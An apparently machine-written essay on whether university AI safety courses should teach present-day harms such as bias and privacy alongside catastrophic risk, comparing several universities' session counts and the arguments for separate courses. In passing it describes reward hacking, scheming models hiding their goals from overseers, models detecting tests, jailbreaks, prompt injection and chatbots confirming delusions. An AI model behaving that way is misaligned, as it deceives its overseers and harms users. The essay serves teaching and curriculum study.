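# Bias, Fairness and Present-Day Misuse in Courses on Catastrophic AI Risk

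## What counts as AI safety, AI ethics and present-day harm

University courses on AI safety teach how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and what researchers, companies and governments can do to prevent it. Instructors disagree about which harms belong in such a course. Some cover only the largest, in which AI might kill people on a mass scale or permanently escape human control. Others also include sessions on harms that AI systems cause today, such as discriminatory hiring decisions, leaks of private data, disinformation and fraud. Still others would move those subjects to a separate course, usually called AI ethics.

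The choice is hard mostly because sessions are scarce. Suppose an instructor has twelve weekly sessions for a course that the catalogue already lists as "AI safety". Spending three on bias and privacy gives those subjects a time share (the fraction of class sessions a subject gets) of a quarter, but leaves three fewer sessions for topics such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. The instructor can't decide by looking up "AI safety", because the meaning of the term is part of what people disagree about.

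### The basic terms, with a case of each

AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. People disagree about whether it includes bias and privacy. A large part of AI safety is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its designers or users intend. AI ethics is work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use.

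Present-day harms are those AI already causes, and four kinds matter most for syllabi. The first is discrimination, the unfair treatment of people because of attributes such as race, gender or age. It often results from bias, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines as systematic error that favours certain groups or worldviews. In a standard example, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

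Privacy is a person's right to control how others access or process data about them. A language model can violate it accidentally when it reveals sensitive details from its training data to a stranger. People can also violate it deliberately by using an AI system to infer private facts about someone from large amounts of data. Bengio lists both kinds of violation, but adds that, as of early 2025, researchers had not found evidence of widespread privacy violations from general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many tasks).

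Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive. If there is no intent to deceive, it is usually called misinformation. A clear example of disinformation is a political operative using a language model to write thousands of posts in the voices of invented voters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread.

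Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as fraud, harassment or cyberattack. Criminals already use cloned voices to impersonate people and trick others out of money. Reports of such crimes are common, but nobody has good statistics on how often they occur.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is its extreme form, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. The most concrete case so far concerns biological weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The other main case is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In both cases, the evidence is about what could happen,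 not about something that has already happened.

These categories overlap. "Misuse" describes intent and "catastrophic" describes the scale of the damage, so bioterrorism aided by a chatbot falls under both. An instructor who leaves misuse to the ethics course therefore omits one of the main catastrophic risks, perhaps without noticing.

### How two research communities formed

Researchers who study loss of control and those who study discrimination mostly belong to different communities. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace both communities to older work in technology ethics, the social study of science and safety engineering, but say they became distinct fields in the mid-2010s, when AI systems were entering practical use.

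The AI safety community began with arguments about machines that did not yet exist. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, name the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as its founders. Bostrom argued that the outcomes of superintelligent AI could be so good or so bad that alignment research has to come first. Yudkowsky holds that a superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would cause human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority, later shaped much of the field's direction.

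The text that turned these worries into a programme for engineers has a noticeably different tone. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out to study accidents, meaning cases where a designer had some task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean (negative side effects).
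- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It can't keep asking people what they want to keep, so it may throw out somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers (scalable oversight).
- It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It carries its office habits onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

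"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately avoids superintelligence in its examples. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios tended to produce needlessly speculative discussion, and that practical problems in existing machine learning were a better starting point.

The AI ethics community started from existing harms. It drew on older traditions of studying how algorithms affect society and, according to Bo and colleagues, gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Its standard references include Buolamwini and Gebru's study and Safiya Noble's 2018 book on racism in search engine results. The field also acquired academic venues early. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) date its two main conferences to 2018: AIES, on AI, ethics and society, and FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency.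 AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, and much of its work circulates as preprints and blog posts. An instructor who wants to cover both fields therefore has to assemble the reading list from two different kinds of literature.

The two groups also explain failure differently. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective served, and what historical inequalities went into the data and the institution around it. Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep the groups apart. Ethics researchers object that talk of speculative extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Safety researchers, or at least engineers, object that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model. Researchers from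 the two groups seldom write papers together.

### Narrow and wide definitions of AI safety

The meaning of "AI safety" can vary even within one course page. IIT Kharagpur (2026), an Indian engineering institute, opens the page for its spring 2026 AI safety course with the policy researcher Helen Toner's definition of the field as "technical solutions to ensure that AI systems operate safely and reliably". The next paragraph defines AI safety as an interdisciplinary field concerned with preventing "accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences", and includes machine ethics, norms and policy. A session on privacy law would fit the second definition but not the first.

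The syllabus that follows these two definitions is closer to the first. None of its seventeen topics names bias or privacy, and most are techniques for training, attacking, editing or inspecting language models. The syllabus may still cover present-day harms through these techniques. One topic is machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data from a model. Bengio notes that researchers first proposed it to protect privacy and copyright. Another is watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated content.

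In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the wide definition, which they call the Safety Conception. On this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so work on biased software counts just as work on rogue AI does. They think many researchers would accept this if asked, but that people in the field often act as if a narrower definition were true. On the narrower definition, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, as they quote it, contains both ideas. It begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks.

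Definitions of AI safety can be narrow in different ways. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field by size of harm. Amodei and colleagues limited it by cause, equating AI safety with accident risk and setting deliberate abuse aside. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also goes by intent and reserves "safety" for unintended harm. Others limit the field by method and treat it as a branch of safety engineering, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude conceptual work on alignment and many governance proposals. A definition by size excludes hiring software that marks down women because of skewed training data, even though this looks very much like an accident. It includes an engineered pathogen, which a definition limited to accidents would exclude. Two instructors could therefore both say that they teach AI safety "in the narrow sense" and cover largely different material.

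The 2016 paper also gives little support for excluding fairness from AI safety. Amodei and colleagues left privacy, fairness, security and abuse for others to work on, but they listed all four under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". They said that many such topics were closely related to accidents or overlapped with them, and they expected fruitful intersections.

The wide definition does not cover all of AI ethics, because a fair amount of AI ethics is not about reducing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention questions about who may legitimately hold power, about justice for people whom a system has already wronged, and about whether anyone can measure fairness at all. Even an instructor who fully accepts their definition would have reason to leave some of these questions to an ethics course. Another worry is that the word "safety" directs attention to harm that people can see.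 *AI Safety* (2024), a critical essay on the term, argues that structural harm could pass as "safe AI" so long as it stays out of sight. For example, job applicants whom a program ranks too low rarely find out, so few can report it.

### The scope of the *International AI Safety Report*

The same question came up, with higher stakes than for a syllabus, in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its early editions were broad. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has sections on bias and on privacy. In the first full edition, of January 2025, Bengio put bias among the malfunctions, between unreliability and loss of control, and privacy among the systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI across society.

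The second edition, of February 2026, is narrower. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote names bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects that the previous edition covered and this one does not. The glossary changed as well: the 2025 entries for bias, discrimination, disinformation and fairness are gone, while privacy keeps its entry. (Even the British institute that supplies the secretariat had by then exchanged "Safety" for "Security" in its name.)

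Bengio and colleagues left bias out because they wanted to concentrate on questions where the science is most uncertain, and to complement other assessments, including a United Nations scientific panel, that cover fairness, accountability and privacy. These reasons don't imply that bias is not a safety problem. They still define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or through malfunctions. The previous year's list of malfunctions included bias, so a badly biased system would presumably not count as safe. An instructor can also leave bias to others, but a university may have no other course that covers it.

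The 2026 edition cut bias and privacy but kept scams, blackmail, sexual deepfakes, manipulation and cyberattacks, most of which criminals already commit. It is therefore a model for dropping only about half of the present-day harms from a course.

### Three answers and where they part

Instructors can take three main views on whether present-day harms belong in an AI safety course. The separate-courses view is that universities should teach catastrophic risk and present-day harms as different subjects. The broad-course view is that an AI safety course should give present-day harms a large share of its time for their own sake. The shared-mechanism view is that present-day harms belong in the course where they have the same causes or remedies as catastrophic risks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes an approach similar to the shared-mechanism view, pairing three of the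 five problems from the original 2016 paper with real-world cases.

People who hold these views disagree on four points. The first is whether the two sets of harms share enough concepts and methods to make one subject, or whether a course that covers both is really two half-courses. The second is student demand, since students may enrol for one kind of material and resent the other. The third is the instructor's standing with colleagues and institutions, some of whom may regard a course on extinction as unserious, or a course that omits fairness as negligent. The fourth is what students infer from the division of class time. Nine sessions on loss of control and one on discrimination could lead them to think loss of control matters more, whether or not the instructor meant to suggest it.

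## How existing courses divide their time

Instructors who publish their schedules have already settled the matter for their own courses, week by week. One way to compare what they chose is to sort each course's sessions into four groups:

- Present-day harms: the session concerns discrimination, privacy, surveillance, disinformation, current misuse or another injury that people already suffer from AI, such as a self-driving car crash or emotional dependence on a chatbot. A technique that mainly addresses one of these harms goes here too.
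- Catastrophic risk: the session concerns mass death, loss of human control, or AI systems too capable for people to supervise.
- Methods serving both: the session teaches something useful against either kind of harm, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules).
- Other: everything else, including introductions, machine learning basics, general ethics, economics and regulation.

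Each session is classified by its title and listed contents. If the contents fall clearly into two groups, the session counts as half a session for each. Quizzes, optional project help and days reserved entirely for student presentations don't count.

### Harvard, session by session

Harvard's *CS 2881R* is a good test of this rule because several of its thirteen sessions are hard to classify. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught the graduate-level course in fall 2025.

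Four sessions teach methods useful for both: how companies train language models, how attackers break them, how to write and test a model specification (a document that sets out how a model should behave), and interpretability. The sessions on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and scheming (a model hiding its real goals from its overseers) belong under catastrophic risk.

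The session of 16 October, "Capabilities vs. Safety", counts as catastrophic risk because Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that he was moving his material on responsible scaling (company rules that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models) and catastrophic risks to that date. The session has no listed contents, and its title alone would probably have put it under methods.

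"Content Policies" and "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion" go under present-day harms. The topics listed for "Content Policies" are moderation, platform governance and enforcement, which mostly concern everyday misuse, though content policies also forbid help with biological weapons. "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion" is classified by its title because its listed topics, regulation and audits, don't match the title and may be left over from an earlier draft.

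Half of "Military & Surveillance Applications of AI" counts as present-day harm, because it covers mass surveillance. The other half counts as catastrophic risk, because autonomous weapons and escalation between states could cause mass deaths. The introduction, a session on economic impacts and a closing session on possible futures count as "other".

That makes 2.5 sessions on present-day harms, 3.5 on catastrophic risk, four on methods and three on other subjects. Counting content policies under methods instead would reduce the total for present-day harms to 1.5, so a difference of one session between courses means little.

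### Six courses compared

Three more AI safety courses have schedules detailed enough to count: Stanford's CS120 (2025), UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) and Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025). For contrast, the table also includes an ethics course from the University of Michigan (2026) and an AI literacy course whose weekly topics appear in UT Austin's *Pre-Class Modules*. Percentages are safer to compare than raw counts because a session lasts 80 minutes at UC San Diego and almost three hours at Harvard.

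| Course | Sessions | Present-day harms | Catastrophic risk | Methods serving both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, fall 2025 | 13 | 2.5 (19%) | 3.5 (27%) | 4 (31%) | 3 (23%) |
| Stanford, autumn 2025 | 18 | 2 (11%) | 1 (6%) | 10.5 (58%) | 4.5 (25%) |
| UC San Diego, fall 2025 | 16 | 5 (31%) | 1 (6%) | 5 (31%) | 5 (31%) |
| Princeton, spring 2025 | 11 | 0.5 (5%) | 0.5 (5%) | 7 (64%) | 3 (27%) |
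| University of Michigan, winter 2026 | 27 | 10 (37%) | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) | 15 (56%) |
| UT Austin, fall 2024 | 14 | 2 (14%) | 1 (7%) | 0 | 11 (79%) |

Anyone who expects AI safety courses to be mostly about extinction will find these numbers surprising. The four safety courses have 58 sessions between them, of which ten concern present-day harms and only six concern catastrophic risk. Harvard is the only one that gives catastrophic risk more time than present-day harms. In all four, methods take the largest share or tie for it. (Four courses at prominent American universities are not a sample of the field, of course.)

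The ten sessions on present-day harms cover chatbots and mental health, content rules, surveillance and ways of recognising AI-generated text. None of the 58 titles mentions bias, discrimination or fairness, the topics a critic of AI safety courses would ask for first, and only one mentions privacy. An instructor can therefore truthfully say that a safety course covers present-day harms even if it has no session on bias, the harm that ethics researchers have studied most.

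Stanford comes closest to an exception. Its course description includes "fairness and data limitations", which the lecture on the impact of data probably covers. Two sessions count as present-day harms. One has guests from OpenAI on AI and mental health, and the other, "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype", counts mainly because its title includes "today". Deborah Raji, whose best-known work audits face-analysis software for bias, also had a guest slot with no announced topic. If she spoke about that work, the count should be three. A year earlier, Stanford (2024) had a guest session called "Multivalue Alignment and AI Ethics". The newer schedule omits that session and adds the one on mental health.

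San Diego's high figure depends on three lectures about watermarking AI-generated content. They count as present-day harms because watermarks are mainly useful against plagiarism, deepfakes and other content that passes as human. Moving them to methods would leave two lectures on present-day harms, one on AI detectors and one on privacy and copyright.

The privacy lecture shares a week, headed "Societal Risks", with a lecture on existential threats. On Tuesday the instructor, Yu-Xiang Wang, taught differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds random noise to a computation so that the result reveals almost nothing about any one person. Students then presented an attack on privacy and asked whether the same mathematics could solve copyright problems. On Thursday they got an overview of existential risk, a segment on "AI Doomers vs Boomers", and a discussion of their own opinions. Contrary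 to the usual stereotype, Wang taught the present-day harm as a technical subject and left the catastrophic one for debate.

Privacy and fairness can take up a far larger share of a course built around them. One American graduate seminar on responsible AI spent 16 of its 25 class meetings in spring 2025 on these two topics, including whole sessions on statistical measures of fairness, trade-offs between those measures, and bias in language models. No session was on catastrophic risk. A six-session unit labelled "safety" covered topics such as data poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which the San Diego course also teaches. A student could learn much the same techniques in either course but get a different idea of their purpose.

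Shorter courses outside the degree system tend to be closer to the narrow definition of AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI risks, runs a six-week course. A participant's summary, *Technical AI Safety* (2025), lists its subjects by area, not by session, including training safer models, evaluations, and deception and scheming. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by students at MIT, has separate units on trends and timelines, badly specified goals ("outer alignment"), and models that learn the wrong goals ("inner alignment"). Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day intensive, was somewhat broader, with one of its four topics covering the sociotechnical side of alignment, meaning how systems interact with the people and institutions around them.

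### How bias dropped out of the Harvard course

Barak at first intended to cover bias. In July 2025 he asked for ideas in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Call for suggestions*. He wanted to include various ways AI could go wrong, and named eight: malfunction, misuse, societal upheaval, arms races, surveillance, bias, misalignment and loss of control. He also intended 80% of the course to be technical.

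None of the people who replied asked for more on bias or privacy. A researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to contain untrustworthy AI systems, wanted a good part of the course to be about scheming. Others proposed takeoff speeds (how quickly AI might go from human-level to far beyond it), decision theory, and legal tools against catastrophe. These priorities are unsurprising on LessWrong, where much of the AI safety community formed. Fairness researchers would presumably have suggested different topics.

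Later that month, Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* listed 19 questions that the course might consider. The list still included mass surveillance, under a question about individual freedoms, but mentioned privacy only as one reason to make a model "unlearn" something. It no longer mentioned bias, though a general question about the risks of AI could have included it. Barak warned that the class would probably not get to many of the questions.

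In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, three students, Jay, Natalia and Atticus, wrote up the first lecture and listed the failure modes that Barak presented, roughly ordered "from classic to sci-fi". The list included deepfakes, propaganda, surveillance, job displacement and emotional attachment, but not bias.

In the final schedule, surveillance got part of one session, and neither privacy nor unlearning got any. Emotional reliance, which was on neither July list, got its own session. Both Harvard and Stanford covered the subject, possibly because chatbots that fed users' delusions were in the news that year. Students' comments in Harvard's course evaluation (2025) mention the lectures on content policy and economics, so both took place.

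The schedule doesn't support the idea that the 80% target left no room for bias. About seven of the thirteen sessions were technical, even on a generous count that includes recursive self-improvement and the session on capabilities. Barak observed that the projects and experiments were technical while the lectures were sometimes more "philosophical". He called the result a "tasting menu", in which many topics deserved a course of their own. The course had room for non-technical subjects, and he used it for economics, military uses and forecasts. Bias can also be taught as a technical subject, as it was in the seminar that spent whole sessions on statistical fairness.

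### Existential risk in ethics and literacy courses

Ethics courses give existential risk little time, much as safety courses do with bias. The Michigan course has 27 sessions, including five on surveillance and four on fairness, but just one on "AI Safety and existential threats". That session is the last of four in a unit on autonomous vehicles, after a guest lecture on vehicle safety. A session near the end of term on whether AI can be aligned with human values could arguably count as a second.

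The University of Texas at Austin expanded its course after one year. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, a one-credit series of fourteen lectures in fall 2023 for which 788 people signed up. Disinformation and bias got a lecture each, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the only one on alignment and existential threats. In fall 2024 the course was worth three credits, but it still had one week for disinformation, one for bias and one for alignment and existential threats. The longer course covered its topics in more depth but in the same proportions. Both versions spent most of their weeks explaining how AI works, which left little time for either present-day harms or existential threats.

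There is rarely a separate ethics course that an instructor can rely on to cover bias. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026), a review of syllabi from US computing courses, found that AI ethics is most often part of a broader technical course, and that most courses give it only one or two sessions. Algorithmic bias and privacy are among the usual themes. Many computing students therefore get an hour or two in total on these subjects, about as much time as existential risk gets at Michigan or Texas.

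### Technical practice in safety and ethics courses

Courses also differ in what students do with a subject. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) compares nine offerings, six from outside Japan and three from inside it, by their orientation and how much structured technical practice they include. That practice could be attacking a model, inspecting its internals, replicating a paper or auditing a system for bias.

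A student-led course at Berkeley, a trustworthy machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford's CS120 all included substantial practice. BlueDot's programme included some, depending on the track. The four offerings oriented towards ethics, governance or human-centred AI included little practice, or an amount that varied by section. In the University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice", for instance, students study hiring, policing, healthcare and welfare through lectures, case discussions and workshops, then write a paper of five to ten pages.

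This comparison is rough. Tan and colleagues call it illustrative, and they did not count sessions. They also describe a Princeton seminar inconsistently, mentioning coding projects in their text but listing its technical practice as "limited" in their table. The pattern still matters, because students who learn about discrimination through essays and about robustness through experiments may conclude that only robustness is engineering. Discrimination can also be taught through technical practice, which Tan and colleagues define to include bias audits.

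Their own course changed in a way similar to Harvard's. They justify it by the risks of systems already in use, and name bias, unreliable answers and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) in the first lines. The course had seven weekly blocks and was taught to 35 students at a Japanese science and engineering university. The first two blocks covered machine learning, the next four were largely about alignment, and the last was for final presentations. The four alignment blocks included guest talks on how to build a transformer (the design behind current language models), on agent foundations and on agent safety. The learning objectives included privacy, but no week was about bias or privacy. Students could choose such a topic for their final project.

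### Two models from the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, has produced two quite different kinds of teaching material. Its earlier course, on machine learning safety, lasted eight weeks, none of which was about bias or privacy. The syllabus mentions near-term concerns, such as a driverless car that misreads a stop sign in a blizzard, but its stated emphasis is on long-term, high-consequence risks.

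Its later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, is much broader. It starts with catastrophic risks, then covers safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, economics and governance. Fairness is section 6.3, between sections on law and the economy in a chapter on beneficial AI and machine ethics. The rest of the chapter covers wellbeing, preferences, happiness and moral uncertainty. The chapter seems to treat fairness more as one of the values an AI system might have to respect than as a question of whom existing systems have wronged.

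Taylor & Francis, the publisher of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, lists 214 pages for the part on ethics and society, more than for either of the other two parts. The machine ethics chapter takes up 79 of those pages. Fairness is one of its nine sections, and if the sections were equally long, it would get about nine pages in a book of almost 500. No section title mentions privacy or disinformation. The publisher recommends the book for courses on AI ethics as well as AI safety, but an ethics instructor using it would need to find most of the material on discrimination elsewhere.

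### What session titles miss

Week titles are a poor guide to what students hear and read. In the Center for AI Safety's earlier course, most weeks have neutral technical titles such as "Robustness" and "Monitoring", and would count as methods serving both. Yet the required reading in four of those weeks came from a document about open problems in existential risk. Judged by title, only the last week is about catastrophic risk, but the course dealt with it for much of its length.

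Present-day harms can be similarly hard to spot in a schedule. At Princeton, they come up in the second half of a session labeled "Assurance", after a guest lecture by Barak on making models follow rules. The suggested readings include a case study of an algorithm that helps staff screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, and a test of legal research tools that invent sources. Two weeks earlier, in a session on supervising systems whose tasks are too hard for most people, students could read about whose values a model should reflect. In a later session on groups of interacting AI systems, they could read a paper on why language models can't stand in for people of different identity groups.

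Princeton's students chose papers from long lists and debated them, so the hotline study may have taken up most of an hour or not been discussed at all. At Texas, the reading for the week on existential threats included a news report about a present-day harm, AI detectors that wrongly flag students for cheating.

Student projects add another layer. Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) describes 19 of them, and three concern present-day harms:

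- One group tested five language models on drafting legal complaints for people without a lawyer, and found rates of invented case law from 5% to over 30%.
- Another tried three ways of stopping chatbots from confirming users' delusions, the best of which reduced confirmation by 47%.
- A third looked for a cheap way to detect misinformation.

The teaching staff had suggested some projects of this kind, including a benchmark for AI scams and a model of how misinformation spreads, according to the head teaching assistant's *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Three projects out of 19 is 16%, close to the 19% of sessions that Harvard gave to present-day harms. None of the 19 projects was about discrimination.

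## The case for teaching the two as separate subjects

People who want a course on catastrophic risk alone don't usually deny that bias is a serious problem. *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?*, an AISafety.info page for newcomers, mentions wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition and lower credit limits for women, and calls bias one of several real issues. It still concentrates on existential risk, on the grounds that the dangers of superintelligence are "both imminent and of the greatest importance".

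That answer relies on arguments about stakes and timing. Instructors can add two about teaching. The technical material takes many sessions to build up, and students should be able to tell from a course's title what it covers.

### Large stakes and little time

When a bank's software turns down qualified borrowers because of their race, the borrowers can sue, regulators can step in and the bank can replace the software. None of this makes up for the harm, but people are still there to correct the mistake, as they would not be after extinction. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers the threat that AI will replace humans as the "apex intelligence" more serious than bias, though he adds that people need to confront bias urgently.

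The argument from timing is that students may have little time to become useful. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mostly on AI safety, recalls that the most respected forecast of 2020 put transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, many estimates were under ten years, so he wants people to stop calling existential risk a "long-term" issue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. If that's roughly right, a student who starts a five-year doctorate now might finish too late.

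Both arguments make a stronger case for teaching catastrophic risk than for teaching it alone. You could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares believe and conclude only that a university needs more sessions on extinction in total. They also write that they aren't asking anyone to ignore other issues. AISafety.info borrows a comparison from Yoshua Bengio, who asks whether we should ignore future sea level rises because climate change is already causing droughts. The comparison is as good a reason to teach present harms as future ones, and a course on climate change would normally cover both droughts and sea level rises.

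Short timelines also weaken the case for a long technical course. If only three years remain, a twenty-year-old is unlikely to become an expert in interpretability in time, and might do more good in policy or in defending against current misuse. The argument from timing is strongest for someone who expects perhaps five to fifteen years, which is long enough for technical training to be useful but short enough that wasted time matters.

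### What six sessions would cost

Research on catastrophic risk is cumulative. To understand an experiment on scheming, students need to know how training shapes a model's behaviour, why the behaviour that earns a reward can differ from what the designers wanted, and how to test a model that may detect that it is being tested. A session on privacy law halfway through the course doesn't help them learn any of this.

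Suppose an instructor gives six of a course's 24 sessions to present-day harms. The table shows one way to make room for them, using an invented syllabus of topics that current safety courses teach.

| Topic | Sessions before | Sessions after |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and main threats | 2 | 2 |
| How companies train language models | 3 | 3 |
| Badly specified goals and reward hacking | 2 | 2 |
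| Jailbreaks and defences | 2 | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 2 |
| Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | 3 | 2 |
| Scheming and how to contain untrustworthy systems | 3 | 2 |
| Company and government policy | 2 | 1 |
| Recursive self-improvement | 1 | 0 |
| Groups of interacting AI systems | 1 | 0 |
| Present-day harms | 0 | 6 |

The first five topics take up 11 sessions and are hard to shorten because the later topics depend on them, so all six cuts come from the other 13 sessions, almost half of them. The course no longer covers recursive self-improvement or groups of interacting systems. It also loses a session on supervision, perhaps the one on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. It loses a session on interpretability too, perhaps the one in which students themselves look for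 signs of deception inside a model. Students can learn the basics of training in an ordinary machine learning course, but they probably won't find these advanced topics anywhere else.

This calculation overstates how many sessions other topics would lose in practice, because it starts from a course with no sessions on present-day harms. The four safety courses counted earlier already spent about a sixth of their time on these harms, or four sessions in 24, so increasing that to six would take two more sessions from other topics.

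Students also need technical groundwork to study fairness. In Columbia's *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI*, the computer scientist Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi says her students argue most about group fairness (equal hiring rates for men and women, for example) and individual fairness (similar treatment for similar people). They tend to assume at first that the two are the same. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A firm that hires everyone qualified treats similar applicants alike, but hires men at twice the rate of women. To hire 30 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. A class needs a session to work through that conflict before it gets to methods for detecting or reducing bias.

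An instructor also cannot exclude present-day harms merely because some of the material is not technical. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, calls the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety "inadequate", and the invented syllabus above has two sessions on policy. The build-up argument is about which material later sessions depend on. It counts against privacy law, but just as much against a stand-alone lecture on AI and jobs, which few people complain about.

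Some people suspect that courses neglect the gravest risks because of conflicts of interest rather than lack of time. A commenter on the Harvard course was uneasy about Barak's ties to OpenAI, which had written of wanting to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The commenter worried that courses like this would brush such dangers aside in favour of immediate harms that could make AI companies look bad. Somebody else replied that Barak would probably handle the matter reasonably, and that the bigger problem was that computer science departments seldom let the people most worried about catastrophe teach. Barak's schedule gave recursive self-improvement its own session, which doesn't support the commenter's fear, though a schedule can't show how critical the discussion was.

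### Accurate titles

A student who enrols in "AI safety" to learn about scheming may feel cheated by three weeks on copyright and credit scoring. Yudkowsky wants different names for preventing extinction and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He told Albergotti, for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes. Albergotti compares AI safety to workplace safety, noting that the American agency that protects workers from physical injury doesn't also handle job discrimination or retrain people who have been laid off.

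People disagree about what "AI safety" covers. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the field's foundational work had always used a broad definition, and that the British government's new institute was trying to narrow it. David Krueger, a founding research director at that institute, gives a different history in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He writes that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015, and he thinks they were trying to gain legitimacy by including problems such as self-driving cars that crash. "Existential safety" became popular later, as a way to counter this dilution. If Krueger is right, the broad meaning came from the same community that now includes people who want a narrow one.

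The argument from titles is therefore a reason to change a course's title, but not necessarily its syllabus. The title "Catastrophic Risks from AI" would mislead nobody. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would presumably welcome such a name, since it would let "AI safety" keep its broad meaning. If the catalogue title is fixed, a clear course description can prevent most of the confusion.

Defining the scope precisely takes some care. AISafety.info covers only extinction-level dangers, "rather than smaller-scale" ones, from future AI systems that fail to do what people intended. This excludes AI-assisted bioterrorism, yet the same project's answer to *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* is that advanced AI will go well only if people both prevent misuse and solve alignment.

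### Whether students can learn about bias elsewhere

Teaching the two subjects separately is much easier to defend if students can take a good ethics course at the same university. Stanford has one in Reich and Sahami's *CS182*, which ran in winter 2025–26 and combines computer science, philosophy and public policy. Its four units cover algorithmic decisions, privacy, the power of private platforms, and frontier AI.

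The first two units have eight lectures and at least three discussion sections. Students read ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and study trade-offs between measures of fairness. They also learn about differential privacy and machine unlearning, and complete a technical assignment on algorithmic decisions. Six sessions in a safety course could not cover these two units, let alone disinformation and misuse. Probably the best practical argument for separation is that a safety instructor who spends a quarter of the course on present-day harms will still teach them worse than the ethics instructor does.

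Other universities have courses dedicated to ethics too. Georgia Tech's *CS 6603 AI Ethics* (2026) teaches techniques for reducing bias and countering the misuse of data. At Columbia, Salleb-Aouissi's course on ethical and responsible AI covers discriminatory hiring and lending, privacy, and interpretable models. She drew on her own research project to predict premature birth and preeclampsia. About a quarter of the patients were African American and most were White. The model performed poorly on the African American patients, and the researchers had to adjust its outputs after training to reduce the bias.

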